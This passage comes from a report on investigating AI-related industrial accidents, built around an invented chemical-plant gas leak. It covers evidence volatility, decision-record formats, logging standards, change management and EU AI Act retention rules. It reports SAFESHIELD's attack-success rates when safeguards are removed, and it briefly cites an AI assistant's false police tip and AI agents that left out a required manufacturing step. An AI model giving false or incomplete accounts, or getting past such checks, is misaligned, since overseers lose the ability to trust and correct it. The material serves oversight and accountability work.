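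A supervisor's history is also hard to interpret. If the supervisor approved the last 200 recommendations, they may have stopped checking, or all 200 may have been correct. The plant could find out by occasionally presenting a wrong recommendation that cannot reach the valve and recording whether the supervisor catches it. Requiring a written reason for each approval would probably help less, since people under pressure soon type "OK". Solozobov expects this kind of paperwork to gradually stop matching what people do, and does not exempt the proposed format.

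### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in order of volatility: whatever vanishes soonest comes first, so they copy a machine's memory before its disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a separate order for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

1. The memory of the AI chips, which holds the model's intermediate calculations. The server may overwrite it within a single request.
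2. The assembled prompt, which usually disappears with the request unless the software logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which investigators can recover only if someone was already capturing them.
4. The main memory of the computer that runs the agent software. Tools for interpreting it are still immature.
5. Server logs, which are usually easy to recover if anyone switched logging on.
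6. The document store, which changes whenever staff add, remove or re-index documents.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and whatever memory it keeps between tasks.
8. The model's parameters, which are stable but usually in the provider's hands.
9. The training data and the history of how the provider built the model. This layer lasts longest and is often the hardest to reach.

The first three layers will be gone by the time investigators arrive at the plant unless somebody arranged to save them before the accident. For these layers, the advice to "secure it first" therefore applies to whoever sets up the logging. The provider usually holds the most durable evidence, which is often the best for tracing a fault to the model's training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of a financial adviser whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator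 starts with little more than the assistant's reported outputs and later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

The order ranks evidence by how fast it decays, not by importance. It covers only the AI system, so it leaves out detector histories and screen recordings, which are overwritten on their own schedules, and the supervisor's memory, which fades. The document store may need copying sooner than its sixth place suggests, because a conscientious employee might replace the outdated procedure on the afternoon of the leak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their method as an initial framework, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

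### Three designs for a decision recorder

The idea of a dedicated recorder for intelligent machines goes back to *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka. They proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. They did not report a trial of the device. Investigators would also have to work out where in the continuous recording a decision begins and ends.

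Solozobov instead proposes a format that puts everything about a decision into one record, with six groups of fields: its context, its logic, its connections to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. At present, a plant's records of one decision might be spread across the software that runs the model, the software that enforces rules and the system that monitors the computers, with nothing linking them.

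Some of these fields would have been very useful at the plant. One gives the fraction of expected inputs that arrived, and another gives the age of the oldest input. If one of three detectors had sent no data for 12 minutes, the record would show two-thirds and 12 minutes, and software could check both values before anyone opened a valve. Another field records what a connected system does when it fails, such as whether it stops or continues with less data.

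But these fields are optional, so a valid record can contain very little. The ten compulsory fields include the output, the time and whether an override occurred, but not the inputs or the model version. A record reading "reopen the valve", with no gas readings, could therefore pass the format's checks. Solozobov allows such lightweight records, of roughly 200 to 500 bytes, for systems that make decisions very fast. Full records take an estimated 5 to 20 kilobytes, and one simple way of making them tamper-evident might handle only 3 to 13 a second. A plant whose AI system makes a few recommendations a day is far below that rate, so speed is no reason for it to keep lightweight records.

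The format records disagreement with a recommendation better than acceptance. If the supervisor approves a recommendation unchanged and the plant logs this as "no override", the format doesn't require the supervisor's name and doesn't allow an override time. The plant could avoid this by logging the approval as a separate human decision, which requires a name and a reason. The format has no standard field for what the screen displayed.

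Solozobov tested the format only on paper. A comparison with more than 25 existing formats found none that had the same coverage, but this is unsurprising because the criteria came from the same framework as the format. Solozobov extrapolated the speeds from published figures for other systems. The design excludes continuous control and AI systems with open-ended output, so a language model's advice would fit only if the plant reduced it to a definite choice, such as open or shut.

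*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a four-layer framework that builds the record into the way a robot decides. The first layer identifies objects and links each one to the sensor data behind it. The second estimates what the robot can't observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked. The third compares possible actions, and the fourth checks what the robot did against its intended actions. In one example, the robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log records the estimated collision risk, 0.70, and the conditions that would have changed the decision. The robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. This explanation deserves more trust than a language model's because the planner chose by comparing explicit conditions, which are recorded in the log.

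Temel tested TRACE on a simulated robot in a 50-by-30-metre warehouse. The robot made 500 decisions, 100 in each of five situations, such as a clear path, a pedestrian crossing and a forklift on a collision course. On average, TRACE linked 98.6% of the factors behind a decision to sensor evidence. The audit trail covered 99.0% of the time, and 98.1% of decisions had a record of the action, the alternatives and the reason. The last figure conflicts with Temel's count of 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make it 95.4%.

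Even the correct figure would be weak evidence about real robots, because the scores largely reflect failure rates that Temel put into the simulation, such as a 3% chance of corrupting a link to sensor evidence. Temel estimated the scores of rival methods from their designs rather than running them. The measures are also based on whether items are present in the log, and no investigator has tried to explain an incident with them.

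Storage is a more practical obstacle. A robot making ten decisions a second would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of data a day, and a fleet of 100,000 would produce more than 30 petabytes in six months. Temel suggests keeping full detail on every decision for 24 hours, and after that keeping it only for flagged decisions and storing summaries of the rest. This works for a collision, which people would notice in time to flag. But if an error went unnoticed for longer, as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police did for 72 days before Anthropic found it, only a summary would remain.

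### Two draft standards on logging

Companies that want to follow a recognised standard rather than a research proposal will have two options. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it and connects it to the AI Act. Both were still unfinished in June 2026, when Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text had reached its final draft and the European text had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. DIN, the German standards body, lists the international standard with the year 2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

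The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates the enquiry to 28 May 2026 and publication to 30 May 2027, which would be about six months before the Act's logging duties can first apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. If the measure covers this standard, publication could come sooner.

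The enquiry draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows a log to contain inputs, outputs, decisions, snapshots of the system's state, surrounding conditions and even screenshots. Ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can all trigger an entry. The company uses a risk assessment to choose which events to log, and has to justify that choice and the precision of any time stamps in the technical documentation.

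Its list of compulsory information is narrower. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German association of electrical engineers, says the list covers error codes, severity, failed operations and recovery steps, plus context such as time stamps and user identities. The plant's accident might involve no software error. Every program could have run normally while the system read an outdated procedure, so a log built around errors would contain little useful evidence. The risk assessment would have to add the prompt and the retrieved text to the list.

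The European draft defines traceability, which the AI Act does not. For the Act's logging rule, traceability means being able to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a weaker test than reconstructing how a single decision was reached. The plant's log could pass it by showing that the approved version was recommending valve movements, as intended, even if the log did not contain the procedure that the system read.

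In another respect, CEN's draft is stricter than most logging practice because it counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. Examples would include a detector that stops reporting and, arguably, a permit check that the system never made.

### A filled-in record for the plant

The record below combines two faults from earlier versions of the invented case: a silent detector and an outdated isolation procedure.

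| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings, 09:24 to 09:54 | Detector A: 3 to 5 ppm. Detector B: rose from 4 to 9 ppm, then no readings after 09:42:00. Detector C: 2 to 4 ppm. |
| Clocks | Detectors and control system: plant time server. Vendor's server: 1.8 seconds fast, corrected below. |
| Preprocessing | 09:54:00: a second language model summarised the readings as "below the limit at all three detectors for 30 minutes". |
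| Retrieved document | 09:54:03: isolation procedure, revision 6, full text stored. |
| Prompt | Full text stored, with the gas summary and the whole of revision 6. |
| Versions | Model version as the vendor's server reported it; versions of the agent and screen software. |
| Settings | Temperature 0; gas limit 10 ppm; vendor's batch settings unknown. |
| Output | 09:54:09: "Reopen the valve." Confidence "high" in the model's own words, with no measured score. |
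| Tool calls | Gas summary and document search. No permit lookup. |
| Screen | 09:54:10: image stored. It shows the recommendation, the gas summary, a "normal" status light, and buttons to approve or reject. |
| Not on the screen | Raw readings, one click away; the system's second choice, to keep the valve shut for another 30 minutes. |
| Time available | No deadline. |
| Response | 09:54:19: the supervisor's account approved after nine seconds, without opening the raw readings. |
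| Command | 09:54:20: the control system sent the command to open. |
| Confirmed effect | 09:54:27: the position sensor reported the valve fully open. 09:55:02: detector A passed 10 ppm. |

Investigators can establish from this record that the gas summary had no support from detector B after 09:42, and that the same summary reached both the model and the supervisor's screen. The person who approved the recommendation did not read the procedure in nine seconds. Because the vendor's batch settings are unknown, a replay might not reproduce the original recommendation. Investigators also cannot establish from the record whether revision 6 was still in force that morning, or whether the system was supposed to check for a permit before making a recommendation. Those answers depend on the plant's rules and on who had approved those rules.

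## Policy and verification records: what permitted the action and what was checked

The evidence record of the 09:54 decision at the chemical plant doesn't show whether the plant's rules allowed the valve to open. Opening it was routine if nobody was working on the pipe and revision 6 of the isolation procedure was in force. It was a serious breach if a crew had the pipe open or if revision 7 had replaced revision 6 a week earlier. The readings and the recommendation would be the same in either case, because the difference lies in rules and permits that the system may never have read.

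If the action broke a rule, investigators need to find out why the rule didn't prevent it. If everyone followed the rules and a worker was still hurt, the plant needs different rules.

### What a policy record contains

| Policy record | What to store | Question it answers at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or procedure | Full text, revision number, and the dates it was in force | Was revision 6 in force at 09:54? |
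| Alarm and operating limits | Each value, who set it and when | Was 10 ppm the approved gas limit? |
| Permissions | What the AI system could read, recommend and command at the time | Could it propose opening a valve on an isolated pipe? |
| Overrides | Who may reject the system's output or bypass a safeguard, and any bypass then active | Had someone switched off a gas alarm for maintenance? |
| Exceptions | Approved departures from the procedure, with their scope and expiry | Did a temporary waiver cover this pipe? |
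| Responsible person | Who approved each rule, and who could authorise the action | Did the supervisor have authority over this valve? |

Most software displays only current settings. If, an hour after the leak, an engineer withdrew the AI system's permission to propose valve movements, the settings page would look as if the system had never had it. The plant therefore needs a history of each setting, with start and end times.

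Chemical plants already keep some of these records on paper. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) covers US processes that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. It requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and to document safety systems such as interlocks, which block an action unless a set condition holds. Employers must also certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, but a certificate is weak evidence about a procedure that changed after it was issued.

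The rule can also cover software. In a letter to an engineering firm, OSHA (1992) expected employers to include diagrams, flow charts and written descriptions of computerised control and interlock systems in their safety information. Engineers can't draw a flow chart of a language model's logic as they can for an interlock, so for the plant's AI system they could describe only the documents the model may read, the instructions it receives and the checks on its output.

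### SAFESHIELD's decision record

A research system from October 2026 stores the rule behind each decision along with the decision itself. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe safeguards for small language models that companies run on their own computers. The system makes four decisions about each request. It admits or rejects the request, chooses how to handle it, looks for documents to support an answer, and releases or blocks the answer. For each decision, it writes a "Decision Trace" with five elements, which could look like this when the plant's system releases a recommendation to the supervisor's screen:

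| Element | Possible entry at the plant | What investigators would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Release | The name of a person who answers for the rule |
| Policy | "The recommendation must match the retrieved procedure" | The version of this rule |
| Evidence | Text of revision 6 | Whether revision 6 was in force |
| Outcome | Released | Whether a "block" would have stopped the recommendation |
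| Context | Request number and time | What the supervisor and the valve did next |

"Responsibility" here means a stage in the software, not a person. The format also has no dedicated field for a rule's version, although a plant could easily add one.

SAFESHIELD records decisions to allow requests as well as decisions to block them, which helps accident investigators because harm usually follows an action that was allowed. But in the published example of a request that passed, the rule field is blank. The log lists only a "safe" verdict and the default handling, so the request passed because no check flagged it. That may be enough for a question about the capital of France, but a plant should require the log to name the rule that permits a valve movement, and treat a blank field as a reason to keep the valve shut.

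Zhou and colleagues tested the system's safeguards more thoroughly than its records. On 400 harmful requests, attackers got an unsafe answer 0.25% of the time with the full system. That rose to 6.75% without the check on incoming requests, and to 16.5% when the researchers also removed the check on answers. On a broader set of 600 cases that the researchers assembled themselves, the system handled 498 correctly.

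In one experiment, the system still checked each incoming request and logged its verdict, but a rejection no longer stopped the request. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A log entry showing that a request failed a check is therefore not evidence that the request was stopped, and a verification record should state whether a failure would have blocked the action.

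In the second experiment, the researchers withheld the retrieved documents from the final check on each answer. The check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. A check works better if it receives the text the model used. Even then, it can only confirm that the answer fits the text, so a recommendation that follows an outdated procedure would pass.

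All of these tests involved written questions and answers, not machinery. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test whether human auditors could use the traces. They point out that the traces could help locate the stage where each of the 102 mishandled cases went wrong, but they don't report how often anyone succeeded in doing this.

### What someone checked, and when

Verification records fall into two groups. The first comes from the period before the plant put the AI system into use:

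- A hazard analysis asks what could happen if the system recommends the wrong action or fails to warn. For covered processes, OSHA's rule requires a team that includes at least one employee with experience of that process, and written evidence that the employer resolved the team's findings.
- Test results show how the system performed on particular cases.
- Links between requirements and tests show whether anyone tested each requirement, such as the plant's rule about work permits.
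- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
- A list of known limits tells the plant what the developers could not make the system do reliably, such as noticing exceptions in long procedures.

The second group comes from the moment of action:

- An interlock check shows whether the conditions for opening the valve held when the command arrived. Existing rules already keep some AI systems out of this role.
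- Validation of inputs shows whether the readings were complete, recent and plausible.
- A human approval shows who accepted the recommendation, and what that person had authority to approve.

The two groups cover different failures. An investigator could not learn from a perfect test report that a detector went silent at 09:42, or from a working interlock that nobody had tested the system on permits.

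OSHA requires each test record for physical equipment to give the date, the tester's name, the serial number or another identifier, a description of the test and the result. A plant could use the same five items for an AI system, but the identifier would have to cover the model version, the prompt and the document store. A test with revision 6 of a document in the store is poor evidence of how the system behaves with revision 7.

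Safety cases go out of date for the same reason. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that retraining, new data and new tools can each invalidate earlier evidence. It proposes time-stamping all evidence, linking it automatically to earlier versions, and comparing the new configuration's safety with the old one's.

### Management of change

Chemical plants had this problem long before AI, because a safe process can become dangerous when someone alters one part of it. Management of change is a formal review of an alteration before it happens. OSHA's rule requires written procedures for reviewing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any such change, the employer has to address five matters:

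1. the technical basis for the change;
2. its effect on safety and health;
3. any modifications to operating procedures;
4. the time period the change needs;
5. who has to authorise it.

The employer must also train the affected workers before the process restarts, and update the safety information and procedures. If the modification is large enough to change the safety information, the employer must do a further safety review before startup.

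The main exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn gas detector for another that meets the same specification needs no review. In a letter on how the change rule applies, OSHA (2006) wrote that employers don't have to keep a file proving that a replacement was in kind. OSHA recommends tracking changes, preferably in a database, but does not require a log. If a plant classed a new AI model as a replacement in kind, investigators might therefore find no record of that judgement.

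Organizational changes can also require review. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo from OSHA's enforcement directorate to regional administrators, explains that staffing and budget cuts need review if they affect a covered process. With fewer operators, for instance, a plant may no longer be able to carry out its existing procedures. Changes among head-office staff with no role in operations or maintenance don't need review. By this reasoning, the plant should review a decision to have one supervisor approve the AI system's recommendations instead of two, even if the software stays the same.

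### Does a new model, prompt or document count as a change?

The US rule took effect in 1992 and doesn't mention models, prompts or document stores, so whether it requires review of them depends on how one reads its categories. The case for review is strong whenever the system can influence a covered process.

A new model version is a replacement in kind only if it satisfies the design specification. A gas detector's specification gives its range, accuracy and response time. A specification for the plant's model would have to state, among other things, how often the model is allowed to miss an exception in a procedure. Without a written specification, the plant cannot show that the new version is a replacement in kind, even if the vendor believes it is better.

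A prompt can serve as a procedure. If a standing instruction requires the system to look up work permits before it recommends a valve movement, deleting it is much like deleting a step from the operators' manual. Replacing revision 6 with revision 7 in the document store implements a change of procedure, which the rule plainly covers. Re-indexing the store is a harder case, because no text changes but the system may start to retrieve a different document.

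Recent work on AI safety mostly supports this broad reading. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) counts changes to prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory rules and document collections as updates, and recommends storing versions of these items and testing them before release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems that control machines, adds recalibrated sensors, new users and changes in what the system is authorised to do. It recommends analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change but repeating the full evaluation only for major ones.

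*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that reviewing every change would halt updates at US government agencies, and proposes a full process only for "material" changes, such as those that shift outcomes by more than a preset threshold. Delay also creates a safety risk at a chemical plant. If approving revision 7 for the document store takes six weeks, the AI system will keep using revision 6 for six weeks after the operators have stopped using it.

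To apply a test based on effects, the plant has to measure the effects first. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple statistic for this:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) are the outcomes that the old and new versions produce for it. *D* is the probability that these outcomes differ, which engineers estimate on a fixed set of test cases. Suppose the plant keeps 400 past cases, each with one of three outcomes: recommend an action, decline to recommend one, or refer the case to an engineer. If the new version gives a different outcome in six of them, the estimate of *D* is 6/400, or 1.5%.

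The six cases matter more than the percentage, because they might all be improvements or all be cases with a work permit in force. The statistic also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions recommend an action but the new one names the wrong valve, *D* doesn't change, so *RADE* pairs it with a separate check of whether the answers are right. And if none of the 400 cases involves a permit, the test can't reveal a new mistake about permits.

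The plant could reasonably run such a test after every change, however small, and require a full review if the outcomes shift or the change affects permissions, limits or safety procedures. It could also run the test daily to catch updates that the vendor didn't announce. A system that learns continuously from its users is harder to manage because its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it.

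### Safety procedures written by AI

So far, the isolation procedure has been a document that people wrote and an AI system read. Employers now also use AI to write such documents, so an AI system can influence an accident even at a plant where it has no part in operations.

TRADESAFE, a US company that sells devices for locking machinery off during maintenance, published a survey about AI-generated safety documents on 6 October 2026. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that the company polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Among the 399 who could see how their workplace produces safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them. Thirty-six percent of workers had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as an outdated requirement or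 a missing step.

One in five said they had seen an adverse outcome linked to such an error. Near misses were the most common, at 11%, followed by minor injuries (7%), failed inspections (6%), property damage (5%) and serious injuries (3%). These figures add up to more than 20%, so some people reported more than one kind.

The survey is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is. Workers judged for themselves whether a document error had led to an accident, and colleagues may have described the same event. If the 3% refers to the whole sample, it represents about 15 people. The published results include no comparable figure for human-written procedures, which also contain mistakes. TRADESAFE sells safety equipment and benefits from attention to the subject.

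Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) expresses the last figure as the 77% of safety professionals who did not report an independent review. Some of them may not have known of one. A named and dated sign-off on each document would show whether it had been reviewed, but only 18% of workers said their employer had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content.

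A sign-off is worth little if the reviewer mainly checks the prose. Training slides from Michigan Tech warn that reviewers at understaffed companies may trust a draft because its grammar and layout are good. The slides describe the most dangerous drafts as 80% correct but missing the 20% that keeps people alive. These percentages are illustrative and not based on data. In a separate survey, the National Safety Council (2026) found that 65% of 1,053 people in safety, operations and risk management considered overreliance a key risk of AI. A safety-software company co-sponsored the survey.

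In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small drug manufacturer in Michigan that it had inspected the previous October. The owner had told inspectors that the company used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA cited the company for failing to review these documents. Inspectors also found that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, although the law requires it. The owner said she hadn't known of this requirement because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

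The FDA did not forbid the use of AI, but if the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for this work. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist describes the letter as probably the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building and drugs released without tests for microbes. The letter doesn't link the AI-written documents to any injury, and it concerns drug quality rather than the safety of the company's workers.

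As the missing validation shows, a reviewer can read every sentence an AI system wrote, find them all correct and still miss a requirement the system left out. To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a separate list of what the document must contain. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a proposal for medical devices, links each AI-drafted safety item to its source. Experts approve every item, and if the source later changes, the software flags the items that depend on it for another review. With links like these, the plant would at least know which of its documents a new revision affects.

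### A correct answer from an outdated procedure

Suppose now that all three gas detectors worked on the day of the accident and that gas stayed below 10 ppm for the full 30 minutes. Revision 6 allowed reopening under those conditions. After a near miss, the plant had issued revision 7, which also forbids reopening while a work permit is in force for the pipe. A worker was replacing a gasket under such a permit when the valve opened. The plant's records contain the following:

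| Type of record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The system retrieved the whole of revision 6 and recommended reopening. It did not look up permits. |
| Policy | Revision 7 came into force 15 days before the accident. |
| Policy | A work permit for the pipe was in force from 08:30 to 12:00. |
| Verification, before release | The system passed all 50 test cases, which engineers had written from revision 6. Nobody repeated the tests for revision 7. |
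| Verification, change review | The form for revision 7 has every signature. It lists the control-room manual, the intranet and operator training as items to update, but not the AI system's document store. |
| Verification, training | The supervisor completed training on revision 7. |
| Verification, moment of action | An automated check confirmed that the recommendation matched the retrieved procedure. The supervisor approved after nine seconds. |

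The model correctly applied the text it received. Investigators who had only the evidence record might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the model, and a replay would have produced the same recommendation from the same text. By comparing the evidence with the policy record, they can see within minutes that the system was using a superseded procedure. They can then find the cause in the change-review form, which did not prompt the people who updated the manual to update the document store.

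The supervisor had learned the new rule two weeks before giving approval, but the screen showed neither the revision number nor the permit. Blaming the supervisor would leave both omissions in place for the next shift.

OSHA's rule requires an employer to begin investigating a release that was, or could have become, catastrophic within 48 hours. The report must include the contributing factors and any recommendations, and the employer must keep it for five years. Here the obvious recommendation is to add the document store to the change-review form, though that depends on someone filling in the form correctly every time. The plant could also make the AI system reject any procedure whose revision number doesn't match the official register. An interlock tied to the permit system would protect workers better, because it would keep the valve shut while anyone had a permit to work on the pipe,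 regardless of which revision the AI system had read or what the supervisor had approved.

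## What the law requires to be kept, and for how long

Investigators could explain the accident at the chemical plant because the plant still had the text of revision 6, the work permit and the change-review form. Deleting some of these records before anyone asked for them might have been legal. In the EU, how long a company must keep a record depends largely on whether the record describes an AI system in general or shows what the system did on a particular day. US workplace law sets retention periods for records of injuries, exposures and hazards, but not for an AI system's output.

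### Logs and technical documentation

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" AI systems, which either belong to certain regulated products or are intended for one of a list of sensitive uses. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented case, the AI vendor is the provider and the plant is the deployer.

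Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. In the text published by the European Commission, the logs should help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. A log could serve all three purposes by recording errors, shutdowns and the number of recommendations that supervisors rejected, without recording which isolation procedure the system retrieved on a given morning. Mahale checked the provisions behind each purpose and found none that requires records of a system's internal steps, such as a single document retrieval.

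The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The nearest equivalents at the plant would be the gas readings, the retrieved procedure and the supervisor's name. The European logging standard may set a minimum for systems like the plant's, although Mahale found that the Commission's formal request for the standard only requires the drafters to cover the elements of Article 12.

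The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. The provider's duty is in Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act, and the deployer's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the vendor's server holds the prompt and the model version, while the plant's computers hold the approval and the valve movement, each company must keep its own part, and neither has to keep the full record from input to action.

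Other laws can shorten or lengthen the period. EU data protection law does not let companies keep personal data longer than they need it, which could limit how long the plant stores records that identify the supervisor. The Act also allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A country could arguably use this to make employers keep logs for longer.

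The provider must write technical documentation (Article 11) and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18). Mahale points out that this is 20 times the minimum for logs. The documentation includes a description of how the system's software components feed into one another. Investigators could learn from it that the plant's system looks up a procedure before making a recommendation, but not that it looked up revision 6 on the day of the accident.

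Keeping logs for longer takes up more space and means holding more personal data, which is an argument for deleting them sooner. Space would hardly be a problem for the plant. If its system makes ten recommendations a day and each full record takes 20 kilobytes, the top of Solozobov's estimate, ten years of records would come to about 730 megabytes, not counting images of the screen. The personal data would be a better reason to delete logs early, though the plant could reduce that problem by storing the supervisor's name separately and restricting who can look it up.

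### Reporting and investigating serious incidents

A "serious incident" under the Act is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including death and serious harm to a person's health. Because indirect harm counts, an accident can still meet the definition when the system only gave advice and a supervisor approved it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

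The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone died;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of the law.

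The provider may send an incomplete report first if it needs more time. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This would stop the vendor from replacing the model after the accident at the plant without first telling them.

The ban on alterations protects only some of the evidence. It applies to the provider, so a plant employee who replaced revision 6 with revision 7 that afternoon would not clearly break it. It also covers changes to the system, not the deletion of old logs. Mahale says this article is the closest the Act comes to addressing what caused an outcome, but points out that it doesn't specify any record for the investigation to rely on. The Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025 and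 published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether it complied with the Act. But the office supervises mainly large online platforms and AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It does not supervise such AI systems if they are related to the regulated products in Annex I of the Act or are for critical infrastructure, and these include many of the safety-critical ones.

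### An injury discovered after eight months

Suppose that the leak at the plant was small and nobody noticed it. The worker coughed for a few days, went back to work, and eight months later learned from a doctor that the gas had caused serious lung damage. If the vendor first sold the system in January 2029 and both companies kept their logs for the minimum period, the dates could look like this:

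| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The supervisor approves the recommendation and the valve opens |
| 1 September 2029 | The six-month minimum ends, and both companies delete their logs |
| 1 November 2029 | The plant learns of the diagnosis and tells the vendor |
| 16 November 2029 | The vendor's deadline for reporting the incident |
| January 2039 | The vendor may discard the technical documentation |

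The vendor would have to start investigating two months after it had deleted the evidence. It would still have the documentation, which might show that engineers had written all the test cases from revision 6. Investigators could reasonably suspect an outdated procedure, but they could not establish what the system read on 1 March or what the supervisor saw. They could not replay the decision either, because the prompt would be gone.

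Whether the companies deleted the logs lawfully depends on what counts as an appropriate period. Six months is the minimum, and there is a good case that it is too short for a system that gives advice about toxic gas, since some injuries take months or years to appear. But the companies choose the period themselves, and a dispute about their choice would probably begin only after someone found the logs missing.

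Early discovery would not completely solve the problem, because Articles 19, 26 and 73 do not pause the six-month retention period during an investigation, and investigations can take much longer than that. Deleting logs during an investigation would be hard to reconcile with a company's duty to cooperate with the authorities, but an explicit rule suspending deletion after an incident would be clearer than that general duty.

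### Would the plant's system be high-risk?

All of this assumes that the plant's system is high-risk, which is uncertain. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity.

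The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026 because the old one risked covering more systems than the danger justified. Recital 7 of the amending regulation, part of its explanatory introduction, describes a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It excludes systems that only assist users, improve performance or efficiency, automate tasks, add convenience or check quality for reasons unrelated to safety. A system does not gain a safety function just because it is installed in a regulated product.

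The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the plant's vendor described its product as an assistant that helps supervisors return equipment to service faster, and never advertised it as a way to prevent leaks, the system would probably not have a safety function in this sense.

The plant's system could still be a safety component, because the definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunctioning endangers health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 applies this test even to systems that otherwise fall within the exclusion for assistance and efficiency. The system recommends valve movements on isolated pipes, and a bad recommendation can release gas onto a worker. The better reading is that it is a safety component, even though a supervisor must approve each recommendation. Exempting it because of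 that approval would mean exempting nearly every advisory system, and the approval is a weak reason for an exemption if supervisors typically approve within nine seconds. However, the amending regulation does not address how much difference human approval makes.

Even then, the system might not be high-risk. Annex III lists supplying gas to the public but not running a chemical plant. The plant's system would therefore have to qualify through Annex I, for example as a component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment. Advisory software that the plant bought separately and runs on its own server may not be a component of any such product. In that case, the Act's duties on logs, documentation and incident reports would not apply to it, even though identical software at a gas supplier might be covered.

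Systems that qualify through Annex I may not face all the duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit several of the Act's requirements for those products, including the provider's duties on logs and technical documentation, but not the deployer's duty to keep logs.

### New dates and older systems

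The duties on logs and documentation were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to its recitals, the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

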